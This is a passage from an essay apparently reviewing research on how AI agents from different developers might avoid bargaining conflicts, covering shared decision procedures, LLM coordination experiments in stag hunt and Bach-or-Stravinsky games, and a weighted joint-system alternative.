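*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* draws on that work to make perhaps the best case for leaving the matter to the agents, since sufficiently transparent agents have their own reasons to adopt such strategies. But according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's research plan, agents or their overseers could make early commitments that rule these strategies out. Developers might therefore still have to coordinate to keep that option open, though this would be much less demanding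 than choosing a common rule.

#### Counting on the other agent to think alike

Two agents could also coordinate without reading each other's programs if each knew that the other reasoned the same way. Each could then expect the other to make a fair demand if it made one itself. Oesterheld, Cooper and colleagues found that more capable models tended to favour evidential decision theory, which might seem to suggest that agents could coordinate this way.

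DiGiovanni replies that a decision theory is only part of a decision procedure, the process that leads from an agent's evidence to its choice. Two agents may both follow evidential decision theory but describe the dispute differently, pay attention to different evidence about each other, or use different shortcuts where exact calculation is impossible. Past behaviour may not reveal these differences, because an agent's earlier disputes probably had lower stakes and its beliefs may have changed since. He suggests thinking of rational agents as falling into clusters, where agents can predict each other by introspection only if they belong to the same cluster.

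Even copies of one model don't always coordinate successfully. When Sinishaw and colleagues moved from two-player games to team games with three possible actions, most models did worse than the equilibrium baseline, although each player had the information that the others were copies of the same model. Larger models didn't consistently do better.

DiGiovanni expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, but he argues that nobody has shown that they can count on doing so.

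#### What happens when models talk

Experiments with today's models suggest that communication helps most when the players want the same thing. In a stag hunt, players do best if they all hunt a stag, but a player who hunts a stag without enough help does worse than one who hunts a hare. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), a group of models from four families never cooperated in this game without communication. When they could send a single word, they soon settled on "stag", but nearly half of their attempts still failed.

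Talking was less useful in Bach or Stravinsky. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* reports that when GPT-4o couldn't send messages, it went from almost complete failure to moderate coordination over the rounds. When it could, it improved only slightly and coordinated less well overall.

GPT-4o is an old model, so this doesn't settle what more capable agents would do. Researchers could give agents from different developers different welfare functions, let them discuss which to use, and repeat the experiment with each new generation of models. If clashes became rarer over time, even among agents whose developers had trained them to bargain hard, that would be a good reason to leave the choice to the agents. If the agents only became better at defending their own side's rule, that would support Torges's view.

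### One joint system

Developers could avoid bargaining between agents by building one system that serves all the developers. Torges considers this better for the world than separate compatible systems, partly because a developer would find it harder to back out.

The developers would still have to decide whom the system should favour. Suppose two companies build a system that picks a concert for both. It multiplies the first company's payoff by a weight w and the second company's by 1 − w, then adds the results. Bach scores 4w + (1 − w) = 1 + 3w, and Stravinsky scores 2 whatever the weight, so the system chooses Bach if w is above 1/3. The system always sends both companies to the same concert, but the first company will want w above 1/3 and the second will want it below, so they have the same dispute as before. At least they would have the dispute only once, before deployment, and could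 reject a bad proposal without a lawsuit or a war.

A joint system doesn't need a common prior, since Critch's cake-dividing robot used each owner's own probabilities. But the owners would still have to agree on how much weight the system gives each of them.

Torges expects many developers to prefer separate systems because a joint one would require two organisations to merge their teams and set up a way to make decisions, while an agreement on compatible features would largely enforce itself. He knows of no case where parties merged projects to solve this kind of coordination problem. Britain joined the American atomic bomb project because it couldn't build a bomb alone, and European countries shared the cost of the CERN physics laboratory because none could afford it alone. He is more hopeful about a small number of companies that understand how much is at stake, but competing states may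 be much less willing to join forces.

The solution also works only if every relevant developer takes part. A company that stays out will have its own agent, and the joint system will have to bargain with it. Dennis gave other reasons to want many agents. If there is only one, a single fault can affect everyone, and whoever controls it has a lot of power.

Companies could test the idea by training one model to settle a narrow class of disputes between them, such as those over patent fees. The trial would show whether they could agree on the model's weights more easily than on the features of two separate agents, and whether the company that lost more often would keep using the model.
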